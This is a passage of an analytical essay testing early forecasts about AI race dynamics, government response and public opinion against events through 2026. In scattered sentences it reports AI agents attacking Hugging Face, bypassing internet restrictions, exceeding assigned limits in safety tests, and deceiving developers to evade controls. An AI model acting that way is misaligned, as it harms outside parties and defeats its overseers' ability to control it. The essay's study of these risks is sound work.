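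Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also several months behind. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average lag at four months since January 2026, up from three in Epoch's previous estimate. They also found an average gap of eight points on the index, or between six and seven months of progress at its recent pace. In June, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached a level that Gemini 3 Pro had passed seven months earlier. Four months may therefore be a low estimate, though all of these figures are near the short end of Bostrom's historical range.

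By September, which company led depended on the index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Epoch's index. Artificial Analysis's (2026) index ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and Astra second, with Meta third among developers. If one company were far ahead, two broad indexes would probably both rank it first.

These comparisons only cover models that outsiders can test, and companies have begun to withhold some of their best. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and it gave selected partners access before the public. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Kokotajlo expected companies to stop announcing their advances to keep their discoveries, but Anthropic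 announced the model and shared it with partners. Still, a company that uses a stronger model internally for several months has a lead that public indexes won't show.

### The cost of leading and the cost of following

At rental prices, the training run for xAI's Grok 4 cost about $700 million, not counting salaries and experiments. Developers that follow can spend much less. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 operations, about a fiftieth of its figure for Grok 4. At the same rental price, that comes to about $14 million. DeepSeek's model came out nine months after Grok 4 and scored nearly three points higher.

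Epoch rates its figure for Grok 4 as speculative, and xAI may have used its computing power inefficiently. Even so, the comparison helps explain why the leading group is small while a larger group stays within a year of it. Only a handful of companies can afford to be the first to train at a larger scale, but many more can pay to reproduce the result once methods have improved.

The idea that one project would be far ahead of the rest before AI reached human level has failed. That idea is closer to the image of a lone team in a basement than to Bostrom's view. He wrote that the successful project might be very large or very small, and he did not rule out a lone hacker. His claim depended on the speed of takeoff and has not yet been tested. Given the gaps between developers in 2026, the leader would finish takeoff before its closest rival started only if takeoff lasted less than about seven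 weeks. It would have roughly six months before the best Chinese developers started.

### The race model of 2013

If several projects stay close together, they may race, and each may neglect safety to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a simple mathematical model of such a race before Bostrom's book came out. A close race is an alternative to a lone leader, but it can still end with one winner, because the model assumes that the first AI will be extremely powerful.

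In the model, n teams compete. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

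Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

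s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

More teams make the race less safe, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. More enmity between teams also makes it less safe. A higher µ makes the race safer, because skill then matters more and skipping precautions helps less.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

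| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The surprising result is that information makes the race more dangerous. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on Δ, its lead over the second team:

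safety of the winner = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

A leader that knows it is far ahead can take every precaution, but it cuts safety to stay in front when a rival is close behind. Teams that know nothing about each other cannot adjust their precautions in this way.

Both results have exceptions. Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because the weaker teams take the risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Full information can also be safer than private information when skill matters little and enmity is low. With two teams, µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 67% if everyone's capability is known and 78% if each team knows only its own.

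AI developers in 2026 are closest to the full-information case in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, since they publish test results and independent groups rank their systems. But the model leaves out a lot. Its race has one finish line, whereas companies release new systems every few months and can learn from what goes wrong. Its teams also gain nothing from a reputation for care. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could avoid the outcome the model predicts by building trust, merging or making agreements.

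Later papers disagree about how strong the pressure to race to AGI is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025) describes an equilibrium in which competitors race however large the catastrophe might be. If a rival will deploy a dangerous system anyway, a company that waits loses the prize and still suffers the disaster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the premise that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing may not be in a racer's own interest, because it makes opponents more likely to race and the benefits may be smaller than they seem.

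### Safety and speed in 2026

The clearest support for the race model came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the model, in which the winning team takes more precautions the further ahead it is. With rivals a few weeks behind, Anthropic would seldom meet the new condition for pausing.

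Transformer published an article titled *The end of voluntary pauses* in February 2026, but within six months voluntary pauses had become common. In July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and stopped external cybersecurity tests.

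In September, OpenAI went further and paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given.

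OpenAI's shelved release is the strongest evidence against a simple race. In the 2013 race model, close competitors keep lowering their precautions in response to each other. OpenAI trailed Anthropic on Artificial Analysis's index at the time, yet it withheld a newer model that might have improved its position.

The earlier pauses are weaker evidence. They were short, and OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in August, so neither gained much on the other. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest run. The companies were also responding to harm their systems had already done to outsiders, for which they could expect to be held responsible. *Strategic Preemption* concerns a catastrophe that everyone shares, and a company may well pause over harm it has done to outsiders while still racing toward a shared catastrophe.

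On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else. *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (Yeni Şafak, September 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to do the same, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

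Altman's reply fits the claim in *Against racing to AGI* that competitors respond to one another's restraint. Outside evaluators could also check each team's safety, which rivals would need before relying on an agreement. In the 2013 model, teams learn about each other's capability, which makes them more reckless, but they never check each other's safety.

So far, though, the companies have promised the step that slows them down the least. Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) that Anthropic released its next model on 22 September, ten days after the essay. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, even though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

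The expectation of a race has partly held up. Several developers of similar strength are competing, and one of the most cautious weakened a safety pledge because of its rivals. But the two leading companies have accepted delays, and one of them withheld a finished product, though under the 2013 model they would have no reason to do either. Neither has yet had to choose between safety and speed while believing that the next AI model would decide the race.

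## Did governments stay out?

A government can make all the developers in its territory slow down together, which no company can do alone. Critics often accuse the early AI strategists of assuming that governments would never try. That accusation mixes three claims: that governments would not notice how powerful or dangerous AI was becoming (inattention), that they would notice and do nothing (inaction), and that they would act, but too late, too weakly or in the wrong way (inadequacy). A useless safety law counts against a prediction of inaction but supports a prediction of inadequacy.

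Yudkowsky came closest to predicting inattention in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He pointed out that a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave a building, even for people who have already smelled smoke. He thought AGI would have no such signal, because leading researchers said they would believe it was imminent only when they could see how to build it with their current tools. He therefore expected that, until the end, people would fear looking foolish if they treated AGI as imminent.

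### The 2013 question about elites

Muehlhauser asked a broader question in 2013, in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* By elites he meant the world's leading decision-makers. He wanted to know whether they would cope without the special efforts that Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought necessary. He then set out an argument for hope and credited its basic structure to Shulman, though he did not endorse it himself or claim that Shulman endorsed the details. It runs as follows:

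1. AI will probably give visible signals before it arrives. Performance in vision, speech and games had mostly improved smoothly, and people could chart how well AI improved itself.
2. If elites see the signals, they will probably take safety measures. They had done so against asteroids, and selfish people have more reason to prevent an AI disaster than to prevent climate change.
3. If they take safety measures, things will probably go well. Leaders can find good experts by simple rules, such as looking for Nobel prizes, and early AIs can help make later ones safe.

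Muehlhauser thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would arrive without visible signals. He also thought that elites often fail to act even with plenty of warning, and that their safety measures would probably be insufficient.

The chance of a good outcome by this route is a product:

P(signals) × P(measures, given signals) × P(success, given measures)

Suppose the three chances are 90%, 75% and 70%, which are invented numbers. Each step is likely, but the chance of all three is only 47%. So someone can expect governments to notice AI and act on it, but still expect them to fail.

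Muehlhauser answered his own question with "probably not" in *Elites and AI* in June 2013. The post collected other people's opinions, which he warned did not represent any particular group. Few of the pessimists he quoted predicted inattention. The cryptographer Wei Dai imagined mainstream elites scrambling at the last minute to slow AI down, probably too late. The economist James Miller feared that the United States and China might both rush to build superhuman AI, even if both knew that haste could destroy the world. Hanson replied that Miller's assumptions were extreme and unlikely, but did not explain why.

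Others were more hopeful. Christiano expected governments to grow more concerned about safety as it became fairly clear, perhaps years in advance, that human-level AI was coming. Anna Salamon argued that nobody benefits if AI kills everyone, so people have a strong incentive to solve the problem together. Even Bill Joy, the Sun Microsystems co-founder who had written a famously gloomy essay about new technologies, found hope in America's decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries.

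The evidence about Yudkowsky's view of governments is thin. Muehlhauser called him famously pessimistic and quoted a 2009 comment in which he said that no competitive or political system would make a crowd of rival AIs safer than a single well-designed one. A reader objected that we can learn little from this comment about how politicians would manage AI. Muehlhauser had also removed a second quotation after noticing that readers had understood it differently than he had.

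### MIRI's search for precedents

MIRI then asked Jonah Sinick, one of the optimists in Muehlhauser's collection, to find out how policy-makers had handled similar problems. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* lists six features that a useful precedent should share with AGI. The threat arises at an unpredictable time, and the world has little experience of it. A good outcome requires difficult global coordination and a lot of careful preparation. Policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem, and the stakes are global.

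| Past case | Likeness to AGI | Tentative finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 financial crisis | Fairly close | A small reason for concern |
| Climate change | Weak, since the harm falls mostly on poor countries and not on policy-makers | Probably little insight |
| Geomagnetic storms | Weak, since the expected losses are far smaller | Not comparable |
| Eradication of smallpox | Partial, since the disease was thousands of years old | Not especially relevant |
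| Cuban missile crisis | Leaders had strong personal reasons to avoid war | Many poor decisions, but more study needed |
| Damage to the ozone layer | Not yet assessed | Perhaps a surprisingly quick response |
| Cyberwarfare | Not yet assessed | Experts disagree about the danger |

Sinick learned most from the financial crisis. Officials had ignored warnings from the regulator Brooksley Born about excessive borrowing, which suggested to Sinick that powerful people neglect unlikely disasters. No existing agency was responsible for some of the risks, so each official could leave them to somebody else. He called the crisis "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will deal with AI successfully. But he had relied mainly on one book, and MIRI said it could not draw confident conclusions from so few cases.

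Governments have since avoided one of these failures. Britain and the United States have had offices for testing advanced AI since 2023, so they can no longer say it is nobody's job. A reader of *Elites and AI* recommended something similar in 2013, a boring government department staffed by people with technical PhDs.

### Who expected governments to take control

Several early writers expected governments to do far more than regulate. In Chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the security implications would lead governments to try to nationalise any project that seemed close to success. If global institutions were strong enough by then, they might put the project under international control instead.

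This forecast depends on what governments believe. In a passage reprinted in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (Carrigan, 2023), Bostrom wrote that intelligence agencies did not appear to be looking very hard for promising AI projects. He expected this to change once prestigious scientists commonly believed there was a substantial chance that superintelligence was "just around the corner". Any project that made enough progress "could then be promptly nationalized". If political leaders also took the danger seriously, they might regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas.

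In June 2023, Carrigan criticized this as politically naive, partly because technology companies were already closely involved with national security. Within five months, another critic accused AI strategists of expecting too little from governments.

Bostrom told the World Government Summit in Dubai that it was too early for governments to try to regulate superintelligence (TradeArabia, *Bostrom*, 2018). He also expected monitoring to be hard, because AI research needed only a personal computer. But research on the strongest models now needs data centres that governments can find easily.

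Center on Long-Term Risk's *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* predicted that the US military would eventually confiscate the leading project from Google or Facebook, unless the military was already secretly ahead of them. Another version of the essay names Google and Goldman Sachs. The essay quotes Sam Altman, who thought that governments would probably "out-resource any private company" once they got serious about superhuman AI. So far, companies have provided the money. Four of them planned to spend $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, far more than any government has announced for AI.

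In *AI Nationalism*, published in June 2018, the British investor Ian Hogarth made the broadest forecast of government involvement. He predicted that machine learning would destabilise economies and militaries, forcing governments to act. He expected an arms race between leading countries, with governments supporting national champions, blocking foreign takeovers and competing for talent. He also predicted AI would become the most important area of government policy. His main example was DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. As the AI Now Institute recounts, he asked whether the British government should have blocked the sale, and whether it should still buy the company back.

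There was already good evidence at the time that governments were paying attention to AI. Bareis and Katzenbach (2018), in *Global AI race*, found that governments around the world had been publishing AI strategies since 2016, and described Germany as rather late. The New Statesman (April 2019) wrote that the public discussed AI's consequences too little but that states had not neglected them, and named Canada, France and India among the countries with national strategies.

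Most of these strategies aimed to promote AI. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays on industrial policy, concluded that national policies had largely reinforced the idea that AI deserves government plans and money. Governments paid close attention to AI years before they did much about its dangers, so predictions that they would ignore AI have to be scored separately from predictions that they would ignore its risks.

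### What governments did

China's government published its plan for AI in July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked Go player. The main events since then are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2017 | China adopts a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 |
| August 2023 | China's rules for public generative AI services take effect |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on safe AI |
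| November 2023 | At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union sign a declaration on AI risks |
| August 2024 | The European Union's AI Act enters into force |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order |
| February 2025 | The United States and Britain decline to sign the declaration of the Paris summit |
| September 2025 | California passes a safety law for frontier developers |
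| December 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and New York's governor signs one |
| July 2026 | The European Union postpones its rules for high-risk AI, and China's rules on human-like AI services take effect |
| September 2026 | The United States and China agree to hold talks on AI, and six American companies sign a voluntary accord with Trump |
| October 2026 | Trump names the head of a new "Super Intelligence Force" |

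At Bletchley, the United States and China joined a declaration that mentioned the possibility of catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States also set up AI safety institutes around that time. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had appointed Hogarth to lead. In 2025, Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

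These rules and institutions deal with different dangers. China's 2023 rules require companies to keep generated text and images within the state's political limits. The European Union's high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and medical devices. Only some of the measures address Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky's worry that people would lose control of AI.

California's law comes closer, requiring large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies of this size. New York's law requires developers to register from November 2026 (WXXI News, *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*,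 October 2026).

### Barnett and the "inattentive humanity"

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) argued that many stories about AI disaster rely on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". In these stories, society either fails to see the danger until it is too late or does little about it. Barnett thought events had already disproved this assumption. He pointed to Biden's executive order on AI, the Bletchley summit, a congressional hearing, and a statement by leading scientists that AI could cause human extinction.

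All this had happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy. Judging from the timing, Barnett thought impressive language models had done more to alarm people than any special campaign by AI safety advocates. He expected governments to do more as AI became more powerful, because people often think ahead and listen to experts, and because capabilities would grow noticeably over years. He also thought people would naturally care about not being killed by AI.

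Barnett did not expect governments to get everything right. His example of a bad technology law was America's Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to bypass copy protection even when nobody infringed a copyright. Some people believe it discouraged research on cryptography. He worried more about hasty regulation than about no regulation, and urged advocates to work on the quality of the rules. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he again predicted that society would respond strongly by default.

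He also gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety regulations with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. His examples of suitable methods were testing a model inside a simulation, using a second model as a lie detector, and examining the first model's internal workings for hidden motives.

California's law partly fulfills Barnett's forecast. It requires developers to report dangerous deception when they find it, but does not tell them how to look for it. The forecast runs to the end of 2034 and concerns only the text of the rules, not whether they work. Barnett said that none of the methods would be foolproof.

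### Objections to Barnett

In a reply to Barnett, Harrison Durland accepted that recent weeks should change the minds of people who thought governments would do nothing useful. But he worried that governments would delay their plans, weaken them, or turn to less serious dangers and then move on to the next crisis. He wanted to see how often political talk had led to real action in the past.

Greg Colbourn objected to Barnett's standard. Colbourn thought disaster was the default outcome, yet the politicians at Bletchley had not even considered a moratorium on more powerful AI. He pointed out that people accepted about a 10% risk of catastrophe from AI, at least a thousand times the risk they would accept from nuclear power. If he is right about the danger, everything Barnett listed would still be inadequate.

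Other replies to *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* called it premature. One reader agreed that they and much of the AI safety community had misjudged how much regulation would come and how soon, but found the Bletchley declaration vague and thought the trend might slow or reverse without further work by advocates. Another possibility was that governments would pass mostly sensible rules but leave a huge gap for open-weight models. Barnett answered that his claim was about the direction of policy. He expected rules to become much stricter as AI became a larger part of people's lives.

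Ulrik Horn suggested that governments had acted partly because of the AI safety community's work. He noted that two of its organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, ranked above the much older Chatham House in a list of think tanks on AI. Another reader doubted that the ranking deserved much weight but agreed that years of groundwork had made it easier for well-known scientists to speak out.

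Horn's objection affects how to score Muehlhauser as well as Barnett. Muehlhauser asked what elites would do without special efforts, but people then made such efforts for years. Bostrom wrote a bestseller, researchers briefed officials, and Hogarth joined the British government. Because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, Muehlhauser's question may never have a clear answer, even if governments handle AI well.

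### The retreat of 2025

Durland's worry came true in the United States within fifteen months. Biden's order had required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and called for the removal of barriers to American leadership in AI. In February, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. AI had become much more capable since Biden signed the order, so this was the opposite of the trend Barnett expected.

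The retreat also shows how little Muehlhauser's rule for finding experts can achieve. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, had been warning since 2023 that AI might wipe out humanity, and he won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024. A leader who listened to Nobel laureates could easily have found his warning, but Trump revoked the order three months after the prize.

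Europe pulled back less. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of these duties were due to start, and delayed those by sixteen months. The same law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The duties for general-purpose models already applied.

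American states moved toward regulation. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 but signed a narrower one a year later. New York passed its law in December despite Trump's order that month.

These events support predictions that governments would respond inadequately much more than predictions that they would pay no attention. Trump's officials knew the arguments about AI risk and rejected them, mainly because they wanted to stay ahead of China. Miller had warned in his 2012 book *Singularity Rising* that rivalry between the two countries might push both to hurry. The American government also remained deeply involved in AI. It rationed chip exports and, in August 2025, agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Hogarth's forecast fits this record better than any claim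 that governments would stay out.

### September and October 2026

The US government began to show more concern in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 9 September, OpenAI called for binding national rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). Trump was not persuaded at first, and by mid-September he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, September 2026).

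On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries. Axios reported the agreement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). In its own statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). The next exchange is due by November, and neither country has promised to slow down. Still, the agreement to talk is slight evidence against Miller's fear that the pressure to race would defeat attempts at cooperation.

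Four days later, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The companies signed voluntarily, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. On the same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026).

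Federal agencies have some powers that do not depend on the accord. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating several AI companies (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, September 2026). Bostrom had expected intelligence agencies to start watching AI companies when superintelligence seemed close. On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, October 2026).

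Britain has gone further in testing AI than in making rules for it. Its AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). This is close to the testing Barnett hoped for. But the British government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September lists no bill on frontier AI, so the institute has no law that lets it stop a release if it finds such behaviour.

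### Scoring each claim

| Claim | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention: governments would not notice | Failed | National strategies from 2016, the Bletchley summit in 2023 and the US-China talks in 2026 |
| Inaction: governments would notice and do nothing | Partly held up | China, the European Union, California and New York passed binding rules, but Washington and London passed none on frontier safety |
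| Inadequacy: governments would act badly | Not yet tested | Human-level AI has not arrived, though the revocation and delays count in the pessimists' favour |
| Bostrom: intelligence agencies would monitor leading projects | Partly held up | The US intelligence chief now leads a force on superintelligence, but the extent of monitoring is not public |
| Bostrom and the Center on Long-Term Risk: governments would seize a project close to success | Not yet tested | No project is clearly close enough |
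| Hogarth: AI would produce a new nationalism | Partly held up | Governments restrict chips and support domestic firms, but AI is not their most important area of policy |
| Barnett: US rules on deception before 2035 | Not yet tested | California requires developers to report deception but does not prescribe tests for it |

Yudkowsky's fire alarm argument was partly right. He correctly said that experts might not agree AGI was imminent. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) that its median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. But he was wrong that people in authority could not discuss imminent AGI without looking foolish, since two presidents have now put superintelligence on the agenda of a summit. Governments have started to act without agreement among experts, which his argument gave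 little reason to expect.

The forecast of nationalisation could still come true quickly. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, written in 2025, argues that existing American laws probably let the government take control of AGI as a military technology, and that officials could steer a company informally long before they took it over. In February 2026 the US Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic drop limits on military uses of its models. The department wanted fewer restrictions on AI, so government control will not necessarily make a project safer.

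The steps before the last one in Shulman's argument have held up well. AI gave visible signals, and many governments responded with at least some safety measures. With the invented numbers used earlier, the chance of a good outcome by this route would rise from 47% to 70% if governments kept those measures in place. The United States kept its main measure for less than fifteen months.

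## Did the public stay unconcerned?

A government is more likely to keep a safety rule if voters want it. Early strategists mostly assumed that the public would pay little attention to AI, but none of them made a dated prediction about it. The closest written argument is Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that people who wanted to put off AI safety work until AGI was closer would never get a clear signal to start.

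### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students in groups of three filled out a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Of the students who were alone in the room, 75% responded, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, so everyone sees calm faces.

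Yudkowsky concluded that people hesitate more because they are afraid of looking foolish than because they doubt there is a fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, but it removes that fear because people know that everybody else has heard it.

He gave several reasons why no event would do the same for AGI. Even inventors often cannot tell that their own breakthrough is near, and people outside the leading project know even less. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.

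Researchers also judge how far away AGI is by how hard their own work feels. Frontier work always feels hard, because companies don't pay experts to do what has become easy. Yudkowsky guessed that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

Finally, an impressive result may only mean that a task was easier than it looked. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, researchers mostly learned that a machine can play chess without anything like general intelligence. Someone can always explain a new achievement this way, so no achievement will convince everybody that AGI is close.

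Yudkowsky also doubted that experts who called AGI distant were basing that claim on a real forecast. At a conference, he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. He also cited a survey by Grace and colleagues in which researchers expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people in 44 years, but to be able to take over every occupation in 121 years. He attributed the gap to researchers giving answers they thought sounded respectable. A reader of his essay suggested instead that the researchers asked about occupations had first given dates for a series of individual jobs and then felt obliged to put "all occupations" later still.

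He predicted that no unmistakable sign, known and agreed on by everyone, would appear before AGI was running. An event that persuaded nearly everyone that AGI was two, five or ten years away would refute this prediction. Growing alarm is consistent with it, because he allowed that the signs might become blatant enough for people to feel able to say AGI was perhaps ten years off. He expected prominent scientists to go on disagreeing even then.

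He also predicted that any general public panic would be unrelated to how close AGI really was, and would be "set off by a Hollywood movie, and focused on relatively trivial dangers".

One reader pointed out that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, and suggested choosing an AI advance beforehand and training people to react to it. Another thought an "AI Chernobyl", such as an AI virus attacking a nuclear power station, might change public attitudes immediately.

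### Public opinion before ChatGPT

The best early evidence about public opinion appeared soon after the essay. In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling company YouGov, and they published the results in 2019 for Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. Of those surveyed, 82% agreed that AI, robots or both "require careful management", and only 6% disagreed. The Center's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that 88% of respondents in the European Union had agreed with almost the same statement in 2017.

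People can easily agree with such a statement, which mentions no particular danger. More people supported developing AI (41%) than opposed it (22%). But when Zhang and Dafoe asked about machines that could do almost every economically relevant task better than the median person, 34% expected the effect on humanity to be bad and 26% expected it to be good. That 34% includes the 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction.

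The median respondent also gave such machines a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. Yet respondents rated harm from AI among the less likely and less damaging of 15 global risks over the next ten years. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that Americans might not see AI as much of a danger, or might expect the harm to come later. They also warned against taking the probabilities literally, since respondents expected roughly eight of the 15 disasters to happen within a decade.

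Even with that caution, the result counts against Yudkowsky's argument. Many ordinary people thought very capable AI was likely within ten years but did not treat it as a priority, so agreement about the date would not necessarily have made them act.

### What changed in 2023

Pew Research Center has asked Americans nearly every year whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally (*Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, 2026).

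| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the increase came between Pew's December 2022 survey, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its next survey in the summer of 2023. By then, millions of people had used ChatGPT and OpenAI had released GPT-4.

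In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

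Nobody can separate the effect of these appeals from that of the products. The timing fits Barnett's view that language models alarmed people more than campaigners did, but the campaigners had been waiting for such a moment and used it.

Greater familiarity has not reassured people. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of American adults used AI chatbots by February 2026, and roughly a quarter used them daily. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

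The result does not depend on Pew's wording. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random and found that more Americans had a negative view of AI than a positive one in all five. In March, for instance, Quinnipiac telephoned 1,397 adults, of whom 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the reverse. In October, Ipsos found that 17% of 2,545 adults considered AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% considered it "extremely good".

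Roser left out polls of people who sign themselves up to online panels, because these can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of young Americans agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same question to a random sample, and 3% agreed. YouGov weights its samples to match the population, but it also relies on volunteers, so its figures, including those from 2018, deserve more caution.

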